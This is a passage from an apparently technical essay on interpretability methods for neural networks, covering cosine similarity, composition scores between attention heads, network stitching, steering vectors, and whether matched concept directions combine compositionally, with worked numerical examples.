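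The border was visible in the early layers of both kinds of classifier, but only the classifiers that had learned to use it still represented it strongly near the output. Following a concept through the layers therefore gives some evidence that the network uses it, which a match in a single layer does not.

ICON's rule for dividing credit among concepts is a convention, and it can credit the wrong concept. If the list includes "dog" but not "fur", ICON may give "dog" a high score for a layer that represents fur. The unexplained share of the variance would be a warning only if "dog" explained the variance poorly. ICON also has the bias that Lampinen and colleagues describe, because it measures importance by variance and assumes that concepts have linear effects. It would probably give the hard feature in their networks a score near 5 percent, although half of the network's answers depend on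 that feature.

### From constructed networks to large ones

A small network can compute a feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for 5 percent of the variance, and this one counterexample is enough to show that variance is not a reliable measure of importance in every network. Showing how often variance misrepresents importance in large models requires other evidence. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of ResNets trained on ordinary photographs, in which simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more for the classifier's decisions, though complex ones still contributed. That result is more reassuring than those from the artificial tasks, where both features mattered equally by design.

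The bias could also affect sparse autoencoders, which researchers commonly train to reconstruct a layer's activations with as little squared error as possible. Omitting a feature that explains 5 percent of the variance adds little to this error, so an autoencoder could reproduce 95 percent of the variance in a layer like the one with the easy and hard features and still omit everything the network needs for half its answers. Researchers can detect such an omission by replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction and checking the network's behaviour, but only if the test inputs include cases where the feature matters.

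Sun and Toneva's results suggest that similarity works better when researchers compare it with the variation among equivalent networks rather than judge the raw score. They did not test this comparison on networks that share a dominant easy feature and differ only in a weak one, the case where Lampinen and colleagues found that similarity fails. If two language models handled grammar alike but did arithmetic differently, the shared grammar might account for so much of their activity that congruity would be high.

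Planting a feature, as Rane and colleagues did with the microscope border, is a practical way to get a known answer in a network too large to build by hand. So far the planted features have been simple and easy to see. A better test would plant a feature more like the sum of four inputs, which the network could learn to rely on even if it accounted for little of the network's activity.

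## Causal tests of matched directions in trained networks

In a large trained network, researchers rarely know the right labels beforehand. But they can calculate or measure how one component's activation affects later components, and so check whether a direction that resembles a concept also has the effects its label suggests.

### What a later unit receives

If a component adds a direction w to a layer with strength a, it contributes a(r · w) to the input of a unit in the next layer with weights r. This expression does not include the cosine between w and a concept vector.

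Suppose a component in an image classifier adds w whenever a picture shows a dog, and w has a cosine of 0.95 with a researcher's dog vector c. If both vectors have length 1, then

$$w = 0.95\,c + 0.31\,e$$

where e is some direction perpendicular to c. The match does not tell us what e stands for. Let it stand for grass, since people often photograph dogs outdoors. A later unit with a weight of 1 along the dog vector and 10 along the grass direction receives

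$$r \cdot w = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.31 \times 10 = 4.05$$

More than three quarters of this comes from the grass. The dog vector alone would contribute only 1 to the unit, so a researcher who treated w as the dog vector would underestimate w's effect on this unit by a factor of four.

At a cosine of 0.95, the remainder contributes more than the concept whenever the unit's weight along the remainder is over three times its weight along the concept. This threshold rises to seven times at 0.99 and about 22 times at 0.999. If a unit's weights had no particular relation to either direction, then at a cosine of 0.95 it would have about a one in five chance of receiving more from the remainder than from the concept, and about a one in ten chance of being affected with opposite signs by w and the dog vector. Both chances should be lower for units that training has tuned to dogs.

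### Similarity between a writer and a reader

Similarity is much more informative when it compares what one component writes with what another reads. Suppose a neuron in a transformer writes w to the residual stream with strength a, and a later neuron reads the stream with weights r. Removing the first neuron changes the second one's input by exactly a(r · w), as long as nothing in between responds to the removal. The dot product therefore gives the direct causal effect per unit of strength. If both vectors have length 1, the change in input is their cosine similarity times a.

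Attention heads need a more general measure because they read and write many directions at once. As *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains, an earlier head can affect a later head's queries, its keys, or its "values", which are the information that it moves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced a composition score for such links:

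$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

The first component writes with the matrix W, and the second reads with the matrix R. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine between their vectors.

Elhage and colleagues applied the score by hand to a few heads in small models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) computes it for every possible pair of components in seven language models. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 of the 620 million neuron pairs have a cosine of at least 0.2 in magnitude, while chance would produce about 14. On ordinary text, the activations of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 had a median correlation of 0.31 in magnitude, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

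Wang also used the scores to sort GPT-2 small's 144 heads into groups. One group of 30 contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which help it copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Freezing all 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7 percent of this advantage. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the group removed a median of 1.9 percent, and freezing only the five known heads removed 60.8 percent. Wang had thus used the weights to find heads that matter for copying and that researchers had missed when they tested heads one at a time.

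Known links are not always so easy to detect with the composition score. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examined GPT-2 small on the same task as Sutter and colleagues, completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had shown that "inhibition" heads stop a later "mover" head from copying the repeated name. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. The links became clear only when Merullo and colleagues split each head's matrix into its 64 components. In one inhibition head, a single component's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's components. Deleting the highest-scoring component generally weakened the inhibition by 7 to 14 percent, though in one of the four heads it had little effect.

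A strong link between two heads does not show what information passes between them. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with different amounts of its high-scoring component. Depending on the amount, the mover head avoided either the first name or the second, whatever the names were. The component carries the position of the name to avoid rather than the name itself, so a search for the most similar name would have mislabeled it.

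The dot product also no longer gives the exact effect when a nonlinear step is involved. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) leaves out layer normalisation and the feed-forward layers, both of which are nonlinear, when it derives the products for pairs of heads. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before a component reads it, so the same write has about half the effect when the rest of the stream is twice as large. A ReLU neuron that receives −5 from everything else still outputs 0 after a writer adds 3. In attention, if two words have equal scores, adding 2 to one raises its share of attention from 50 to 88 percent, but if that word is already ahead by 6, its share rises only from 99.75 to 99.97 percent. Wang therefore describes the scores as showing which channels are possible, not how much they are used.

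### Features of the activations and features of the model

Finding directions by decomposing a layer's activations does not use the weights of later layers. Critics argue that this method is likely to find features of the activations, which are patterns that help describe how the activations are distributed. They say an explanation needs features of the model, which are the quantities that later layers use in their computations.

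Activations reflect patterns in the data. Suppose a network receives people's heights and weights, and no later unit combines the two. Tall people tend to be heavier, so the activations will still vary most along a direction that looks like "body size".

A method may also divide the activations in the wrong places. A sparse autoencoder may learn a single feature for "blue square", as in Grindrod's example, even if later layers read colour and shape separately. The activations would be the same either way, so they cannot show which division the later layers use.

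A computation also leaves by-products. Suppose a network computes the size of a number regardless of its sign, using two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

The inputs 3 and −3 give the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), but the output is 3 in both cases. Replacing (3, 0) with (0, 3) doesn't change the output, because nothing after this layer depends on the sign. A decomposition would still find one feature for positive numbers and another for negative ones, and both labels would fit perfectly.

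Defenders can correctly reply that the two labels describe how the network gets its answer, since one unit handles positive numbers and the other negative ones. An explanation of that layer should include the labels, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that later layers distinguish positive from negative numbers.

They also reply that a layer's activations contain everything the remaining layers can use, and that researchers can check a feature afterwards by intervening on it. However, intervening on a direction close to the one the model uses will usually have an effect too, so the check is better at ruling out useless features than at identifying the correct one.

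Another reply is that a decomposition can be useful even if it divides things differently from the model. This is reasonable for monitoring, since someone checking whether a model has recognised a red square may not care whether it stores "red" and "square" separately. But the same argument would justify leaving the activations as a list of neurons, which also contains all the information. To explain the model by its parts, a decomposition has to identify the parts that later layers use.

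Researchers also can't use the weights instead, because two units with identical weights can respond to different concepts if their inputs differ. Some newer methods combine activations from several layers, but these can fail too. If a layer only rotates its input, a method that predicts the layer's output from its input can carry the useless "body size" direction through.

Wang compared a pair of directions from each source. The first pair came mainly from the weights of all the heads, with a preference for directions that carry information about position. The second was the two directions along which activations in a middle layer varied most. In GPT-2 small, the planes spanned by the two pairs were nearly perpendicular. Deleting the first pair removed 92.3 percent of the copying advantage and raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 1.6, while deleting the second removed 87.4 percent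 and raised the loss by 7.0.

The weights did not always give a more selective result. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the two deletions removed 89.5 and 84.5 percent of the copying advantage but raised the loss by 8.6 and 8.2. A rise of 8 lowers the probability of the correct next token by an average factor of about 3,000. A model this damaged will fail at nearly everything, so its failure to copy is poor evidence that either pair of directions is specific to copying.

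### Stitching networks together

Stitching tests a match between two networks by feeding one network's translated activations into the other's later layers, to see whether those layers can use them. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched pairs of image classifiers that had the same architecture but different starting weights. They used two methods to fit the linear or affine map that translates the activations. Direct matching minimized the squared error between the translated activations and the second network's own activations. Task matching trained the map so that the stitched network gave the same answers as the second network.

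Task matching worked almost perfectly on a small ResNet. Even at the worst layer, just after the first convolution, the stitched network kept 80 percent of the original accuracy. Direct matching did well at some layers but much worse overall, and accuracy collapsed at several layers. The most similar activations were therefore often not the ones the later layers could best use. When Csiszárik and colleagues started from the direct match and trained it on the task, the stitched network's performance improved while the CKA score with the second network's activations fell.

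They then stitched a ResNet to itself with a map that initially changed nothing, and trained the map to reduce CKA while preserving the network's answers. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, successful stitches between different ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. The experiment shows that the later layers tolerate large changes in geometry, but it doesn't show that such changes arise in ordinary training.

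The opposite failure, high similarity despite different outputs, is easier to produce. Rotating a layer's activations leaves the CKA between the original and rotated activations at 1, but it can completely change the network's outputs unless the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate.

A map trained on the task might perform part of the task itself, as the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues did. This is less likely here because the map is linear and applies the same weights at every position in the image. Many of the successful stitches in Almudévar and Ortega's much larger 2026 study also joined layers with low similarity, which is consistent with the main finding.

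### Category membership and similarity in language models

A system told that birds have some property could infer that robins have it too, either because robins are birds or because robins resemble birds. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) investigated which of these two reasons language models rely on. They asked questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", using an invented word so that the models could not draw on facts about real properties.

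The study used 44 categories and 4,032 pairs of a category and an item, and in half of the pairs the item belonged to the category. It measured similarity in two ways, with vectors for word senses and with vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. Similarity often doesn't match membership. On the second measure, a penguin's similarity to "bird" is 0.82, lower than a gazelle's (0.87) or a bee's (0.92).

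The four models tested answered 79 to 90 percent of the questions correctly, so they were clearly sensitive to category membership. But their tendency to answer "yes" also increased with the similarity of the two concepts, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 for the word-sense measure of similarity and 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure based on human choices.

Rodriguez and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to look for the variable "B is a kind of A" in the models' activations. Copying its value from the question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

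In one experiment, they searched using only similar members and dissimilar non-members, so the search could settle on either similarity or membership. They then tested the result on dissimilar members, such as penguins, and similar non-members, such as bees. Accuracy fell substantially in every model and at every location they tried, which suggests that the search had mostly found similarity.

A stricter search used all kinds of pairs, for which only membership gives consistently correct answers. The table shows the highest accuracy found on an ordinary mixture of pairs and on pairs where similarity and membership disagree.

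| Model | Word senses: mixture | Word senses: disagreement | Human choices: mixture | Human choices: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 86% | 81% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral, 7B | 88% | 85% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 87% | 82% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 90% | 85% | 85% | 67% |

The drop is 3 to 5 points for word senses but 17 or 18 points for the measure based on human choices. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models.

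The results suggest that "B is a kind of A" is not quite the right label for what they found, but "entangled" may be too strong. The models' accuracies on the mixture are close to their accuracies without any intervention, and they presumably made many of their ordinary mistakes on pairs like bird and bee. If a model already outputs that bees are daxable, copying a perfectly accurate membership variable into a later step that also uses similarity could still give the wrong answer. The search might also have missed a purer membership direction elsewhere.

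These interventions varied only the nouns, so "B is a kind of A" was true exactly when the correct answer was "yes". The variable might therefore be closer to "answer yes" than to membership. Rodriguez and colleagues ran a control with arbitrary answer words, which did worse. This made it less likely that the search had simply memorised answers, but the control does not separate the two labels. Copying the variable into a question in which the properties differ, such as whether robins have feps given that birds are daxable, could separate them, because a membership variable should leave that answer at "no".

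### Steering what a model sees

The tests of steering by Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compare different ways of finding a concept vector. The models have a vision encoder, which turns an image into a series of vectors, and a language model that uses those vectors to answer questions. To make a model see blue where the picture shows red, Savietto and colleagues change each image vector h to

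$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_{\text{red}})\,v_{\text{red}} + (h \cdot v_{\text{red}})\,v_{\text{blue}}$$

If h has a component of 6 along the red vector, this replaces it with a component of 6 along the blue vector. The strength of the change therefore depends on how red the image already is, and the researcher does not have to choose it.

The colour vectors came from artificial pictures of coloured shapes. The "probe" vectors are classifier weights, and each "centroid" vector is the average for a colour minus the overall average. A third version keeps only the parts of the probe vectors that fit the assumption that colours and shapes vary separately. The tests of all three versions used 60 real photographs, with 300 changes of colour in total.

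They also made vectors for 36 coloured shapes, such as "red square", and tested them on artificial pictures with several objects. The test succeeded only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one, and still reported a third object correctly.

| Test and vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour, restricted probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
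| Colour, centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Coloured shape, probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Coloured shape, restricted probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Coloured shape, centroid | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The centroid vectors did well on colours in all three models, although they came from artificial pictures with only one shade of each colour. Ordinary probes mostly failed. Some of the difference could come from the training pictures, which showed several objects for the probes but only one for the centroids.

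There is also a general reason why a good detector can be a poor steering vector. Suppose that redness adds (1, 0) to a layer's activations and brightness adds multiples of (1, 1). A classifier with weights (1, −1) responds to redness and ignores brightness, so it detects redness very well. But adding (1, −1) to the activations lowers the second unit, which redness never does. Any later component that reads the second unit will receive a signal that real red objects do not produce.

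Savietto and colleagues also found that the models made more mistakes when searching for an object if the picture contained others with similar vectors. When the object was present, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97. These correlations were calculated across groups of trials, which usually gives much stronger correlations than single trials do. Objects with similar vectors also share colours or shapes, so the models might confuse them for some other reason. The steering tests are better evidence that the vectors themselves affect the models' answers.

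### Control without a variable

Successful steering shows that changing activations along a direction can change the output, but not that the network ordinarily uses that direction to represent the concept. The network may normally produce the same output through a different mechanism.

Steering results call for caution partly because researchers often choose the steering strength freely. Suppose later layers respond to one direction, and the researcher's vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with it. Steering ten times as hard with that vector produces the same change along the direction as steering with the direction itself. Success then shows only that the dot product of the two vectors is not zero. The method of Savietto and colleagues is less open to this objection because the image sets the strength.

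A direction can even track a concept and change the answer at its natural strength without being part of how the network recognises the concept. Consider a layer with three units:

| Unit | Activation for dogs | Activation for other pictures | Effect on the "dog" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | adds its activation |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | adds its activation |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 matches the concept perfectly: its activation is 0.71 for every dog and 0 for everything else. If the researcher copies this activation from a picture of a dog into the run for a picture of a cat, the first two units both become 0.5, and the "dog" score rises by 0.5. But the network recognises real dogs entirely by the third unit. The score rises in the test only because copying the activation changes the second unit, which carries no information about whether a picture shows a dog. The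 direction matches the concept because of the first unit, which has no effect on the score.

The researcher has to test the two parts separately to discover this. Copying only the first unit changes nothing, and the second unit never varies on real pictures. More generally, the part of a direction that varies with the concept must also affect later components.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction using refusal, the behaviour of declining harmful requests. If changing a language model's activations makes it refuse, this shows that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change will work against new kinds of prompt designed to get around refusal. The first claim is often enough to control a model, but an explanation by parts needs the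 stronger one.

The vision tests fall somewhere between the two. The swaps worked at natural strength and on real photographs, which is good evidence that the language model reads colour from these directions. But Savietto and colleagues studied only the output of the vision encoder, where replacing red with blue is much like showing the language model a different picture. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how the language model then uses the colour to reach an answer.

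### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Steering along a fixed direction can work in one sentence and fail in another. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) explain this by dividing the effect of a small change into three factors. They represent a concept by a set of words, which for "refusal" might include "cannot" and "won't", and measure how much the change raises their total probability.

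Let v be the change in activation, p the model's probabilities for the next token, and J the matrix that gives the resulting changes in the tokens' scores. Let r_c be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. Then the change in the concept's probability is approximately

$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(r_c)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

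where σ is the standard deviation and Corr the correlation, both weighted by the model's current probabilities. *Capacity* is how much the change affects the output at all. *Responsiveness* is how easily the concept's probability can move, which is hard if the concept's words are almost impossible or almost certain in the sentence. *Alignment* is whether the change favours the concept's words over others.

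A model with only three words shows how the factors work. In three of the cases below, "dog" has a probability of 0.2, "wolf" 0.3 and "car" 0.5. In the unlikely-word case, "dog" has a probability of 0.001.

| Case | Change in scores (dog, wolf, car) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Approximate effect on "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.16 |
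| Weak effect on scores | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.016 |
| Unlikely word | (1, 0, 0) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong word favoured | (1, 3, 0) | 1.30 | 0.40 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

In the last case, the score for "dog" rises, but the score for "wolf" rises so much more that the probability of "dog" falls. The unlikely word has both low capacity and low responsiveness, because raising the score of a word to which the model gives almost no probability hardly changes any probability. The factors correspond to different reasons for a weak effect, but they do not always vary independently.

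Shafran and Geva tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of text. They found a direction for each concept by subtracting averages, and compared cases in which each of three factors (capacity, responsiveness and alignment) was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, the effect of steering was 84 percent smaller when only capacity was low and 95 percent smaller when only responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept made its words less likely.

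A position can have high capacity but low alignment. In the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final position has more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the "green" direction has an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Changing the activation at the word "green" therefore has 3.2 times as large an effect on the probability that the model will answer "green" as changing it at the final position.

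Capacity was concentrated in few directions. At a typical point in the text, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1 percent of the residual stream's dimensions. Directions from differences of averages had 90 percent more capacity than random ones, and probes had 38 percent more. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while accuracy in detecting concepts fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Probes evidently include much that helps with detection but has little effect on the output. This may also explain some of the failures in the vision models.

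Alignment poses the greatest difficulty for a fixed label. For each concept, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would best promote it in each of several passages. For most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different passages had a cosine below 0.2. Low cosines alone would be weak evidence, since quite different directions can have similar effects. But when they used the best direction from one passage in another, its alignment was at most 40 percent of that of the second passage's own best direction, and less than 10 percent in early layers.

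This is close to the kind of variation at issue in the repaired version of Fodor and Lepore's argument. A direction's contribution to the output in one context is at best weak evidence of its contribution in another, even though its cosine with the concept vector stays the same.

The direction may still have a stable role even if its effect on the output varies. Shafran and Geva measure its effect on the final choice of words, after all the remaining layers. A dog direction might always add the same amount to the input of an "animal" unit in the next layer, while the rest of the sentence determines whether the model writes "dog". To find such a role, a researcher would have to measure what the next components receive from the direction and work out how they combine it with their other inputs.

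## Tests of whether matched representations combine

A researcher can test whether a direction has a stable role by predicting its effect in a combination she hasn't measured, then measuring that effect.

### Predicting a new combination

Suppose a unit in an image classifier contributes to the answer "pet". Its input is 5 for a cat on a sofa, 7 for a dog on a sofa and 2 for a cat in snow. If each animal and each setting adds a fixed amount to the input, replacing the cat with a dog always adds 2, so a dog in snow should give 4. If the researcher measures 1 instead, the replacement added 2 on the sofa but subtracted 1 in the snow, so the amounts are not fixed. The parts may combine by a rule other than addition, but she has to choose that rule before she measures the fourth picture, because for any result she could find a rule that fits it.

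*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to join them, and another has memorised the 100 sentences one by one. Nobody could tell the speakers apart by testing them on those sentences. But if both learn a new name from a single sentence, only the first speaker can understand the other nine sentences that contain it.

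To call a matched "dog" direction a reusable constituent, a researcher would have to show that:

- its contribution in new combinations is the one she predicted from old ones
- the combination preserves its role, so that later components can distinguish a dog that bites from a dog that somebody bites
- changing it alters the whole as predicted and leaves the contributions of the other parts alone.

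The contributions need not be identical. In a 1988 paper that started much of the debate about composition in neural networks, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn require a word to make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each expression (quoted in Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*). This requirement is more lenient than the argument Fodor later made with Lepore, and it allows small errors if later layers don't amplify them.

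### Who bites whom

Adding concept vectors does not preserve roles. Let "dog" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "man" be (0, 1, 0, 0). Without a vector for "bites", "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both sum to (1, 1, 0, 0). Including "bites" would change both sums equally, so no later component could recover who bit whom from the sum.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe several mechanisms that would keep roles apart. In one of them, the network multiplies each concept vector by a matrix for its role before adding:

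$$r = Ax + By$$

Here x is the one who bites and y is the victim. Let A leave vectors unchanged, and let B swap the first two numbers with the last two. As the victim, "dog" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and "man" becomes (0, 0, 0, 1).

| | Vector | Cosine with the original "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" as biter | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| "dog" as victim | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| "dog bites man" | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.71 |
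| "man bites dog" | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |

Cosine similarity with the original dog vector does not reveal the dog in "man bites dog". The constituent is still present, though, and the network can use it. A unit in the next layer with weights (0, 0, 1, 0) receives 1 from "man bites dog" and 0 from "dog bites man", so it can detect when the dog is the victim.

Unlike Smolensky's coffee vectors, the two dog vectors are connected by a rule, B, which also turns the vector for "cat" into the vector for "cat" as the victim. Fodor's objection therefore does not apply to the dog vectors, even though their cosine similarity is 0.

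A word's vector can stay recognisable when the word's role changes. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compares six ways of predicting the vector of a two-word compound from the vectors of its words, including a weighted sum. If the biter has a weight of 1 and the victim 0.5, "dog bites man" becomes (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and "man bites dog" becomes (0.5, 1, 0, 0). The direction for "dog" is the same in both roles, so a similarity search would find it. However, a weight of 0.5 could also represent weak evidence of a dog.

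Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention heads do something like matrix binding, because a head multiplies information from one word by a matrix before adding it to another word's activations. The resemblance is imperfect. For example, the matrices in a trained model can carry only part of the information and may not keep roles well separated. The network also has to distinguish twice as many directions for two roles as for one, so errors increase with the number of roles.

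If a network works this way, a sparse autoencoder would probably find separate features for "dog" as biter and "dog" as victim. Wattenberg and Viégas call these *echo features*. To a researcher who didn't know B, the two directions would seem unrelated, despite their confusingly similar labels.

Echo features could also explain why a direction that predicts behaviour well may be poor for steering. In a hypothetical example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's activations. A toxic word then produces one direction at its own position and another at the next. The toxicity of the model's output depends 80 percent on the first direction and 20 percent on the second. A researcher who trains a probe only on harmless words that follow toxic ones will find the second direction. The probe may predict toxic output very well, but removing that direction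 leaves the first, which has more influence, in place.

To test for a role matrix, a researcher could estimate B from nouns that occur in both roles. A good fit on those nouns would be weak evidence if the layer had more units than there were nouns, for the same reason that CCA can match unrelated layers perfectly. The researcher would also have to predict the victim vectors of new nouns and substitute them into the model. If she replaces the vector for the victim "dog" in "man bites dog" with the predicted vector for the victim "cat", the model should output "cat" when asked who the victim was and still output "man" when asked who did the biting.

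Language models may also bind concepts by reference. Vegner and colleagues report that Feng and Steinhardt found matching "binding vectors" that large models use to mark which things belong together, such as a coat and its owner. A binding vector resembles no concept, so labeling it with the most similar concept would be meaningless. The experiments did not test whether the models could exchange the roles of subject and object, because swapping them would have made the sentences nonsensical.

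### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of Fodor's requirements into pass-or-fail tests for networks. They generated pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. They tested five image encoders, including three that other researchers had trained on ordinary images. They trained linear classifiers on the encoders' outputs to recognise either the class or a single attribute such as "vertical".

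| Property tested | What Lovering and Pavlick did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Changed one attribute of a picture and kept everything else the same | About 98% of classes correct |
| Reuse | Trained attribute classifiers on some classes and tested them on others | About 75% correct with the fewest training classes, higher with more |
| Modularity | Removed one attribute from the activations and tried to read all three | Mostly passed |
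| Causation | Removed one attribute from the activations and tried to read the class | All five encoders failed |

The results on reuse are encouraging for matched directions. A classifier trained to recognise "vertical" in ovals could usually do so in rectangles, so the encoders represented it fairly consistently across the two shapes.

The failure on causation shows why this is not enough. Once layout was removed, the class classifier should have guessed the layout correctly only a third of the time, while still getting the shape and outline right. But it still did much better than chance on layout, so it was evidently using different information from the attribute classifiers.

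One explanation is that the encoders represented whole combinations separately from their attributes. Suppose one unit is active for ovals, another for horizontal layouts and a third only for daxes, which are horizontal ovals with clean outlines. If the class classifier uses only the third unit, removing the "horizontal" unit would not change its output. The encoder would then represent the attributes, but not as constituents of "dax".

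But the removal may have been incomplete. The method deleted only the most salient information that a linear classifier could use to identify an attribute, so other copies may have remained. When Lovering and Pavlick removed more, accuracy fell for all the attributes, including those they wanted to keep. They accept that a better method of removal could change the result.

They had also added the class classifier, so the test reveals little about how the later layers of a pretrained encoder combine attributes. They looked for further evidence in the encoders' earlier layers. Attributes became readable before classes did, and the overall error rates were roughly what one would expect if the class depended on the attributes. However, in most encoders the attribute and class classifiers made different mistakes on individual pictures until the final layer. This disagreement is inconclusive, because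 two classifiers that are both guessing will also disagree.

The classes were simple conjunctions, in which order makes no difference, so an encoder could pass all four tests without being able to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

### Vectors that add up

Researchers can constrain concept vectors to combine by addition. *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines concepts as compositional if the vector for a combination is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts, with positive weights. Its method extracts vectors for objects, colours and materials from an image and constrains them to satisfy this definition. The constraint is restrictive because an arbitrary vector in a large space almost never lies in the plane of two others. But if the weights may differ from one combination to the next, "red" could contribute much more to "red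 cup" than to "red car". Because the researchers imposed the constraint, its success is not evidence that the image model itself combines concepts by adding them.

Function vectors provide a more direct test in language models. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how researchers extract such a vector while a model reads a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. When they add the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model often performs the task. Vegner and colleagues count function vectors as evidence for systematic representation because researchers have recombined them in other contexts with predictable results.

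However, order matters for functions, as it does for words. Adding 10 to 3 and then doubling gives 26, while doubling 3 and then adding 10 gives 16. The sum of a vector for "add 10" and a vector for "double" is the same in either order, so the sum alone cannot determine which answer the model should give.

A sum may also need weights that cannot be worked out from its parts. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), researchers represented new spatial relations as weighted sums of vectors for basic ones. They calculated the weights from one pair of objects in one picture, then used the sum to complete an analogy in another. This is a fair test of whether the combined vector captures the relation. But they acknowledge that without the first pair, the model has no principled way to infer how the basic relations should combine. Someone who knew only the basic vectors' labels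 could not have predicted the weights.

"Task vector" can mean either a function vector or the change in a model's weights from training on a task. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) measures how much the effect of adding two weight changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the difference was 0.4 percent for unrelated tasks, 2.5 percent for code and mathematics, and 8.5 percent for code and safety. It was largest, at 9.3 percent, for two weight changes from separate training runs on the same task.

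The last result can arise because two vectors for the same task push the model twice as far in one direction, and its response need not be proportional to the distance. For example, if moving a distance x raises a score by x − 0.1x², moving one unit raises it by 0.9, but moving two units raises it by 1.6, which is less than twice as much. In a smaller model, the task vectors showed no grouping by task when compared, but some combinations still interfered more than others. The similarity of the vectors was therefore a poor guide to how they would combine.

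*No Task Vector Is an Island* (2026) combines task vectors, which are changes to a model's weights, and judges the combinations by performance. Seven of twelve merged models outperformed both of their parent models. One merging method raised the score on code from 37.5 percent for the better parent to 41.2 percent, while another lowered the score on mathematics from 60.1 to 56.5 percent. An improvement shows that the vectors complement each other, but nobody predicted its size from their separate contributions. The results are also only indirect evidence about how concepts combine in a model's activations, because the vectors describe changes to weights.

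### Two-step questions

Language models often have to combine two functions without anyone adding vectors to them. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested this in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* with tasks such as giving the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, or the birth year of a film's director. They found that models able to do both steps often failed the combined task. When Llama 3 with 3 billion weights could do both steps, it still failed to combine them 20 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the task. On four selected tasks, this failure rate was 39 percent for the largest Llama 3 model and 18 percent for o4-mini, a 2025 model that reasons in text before it answers.

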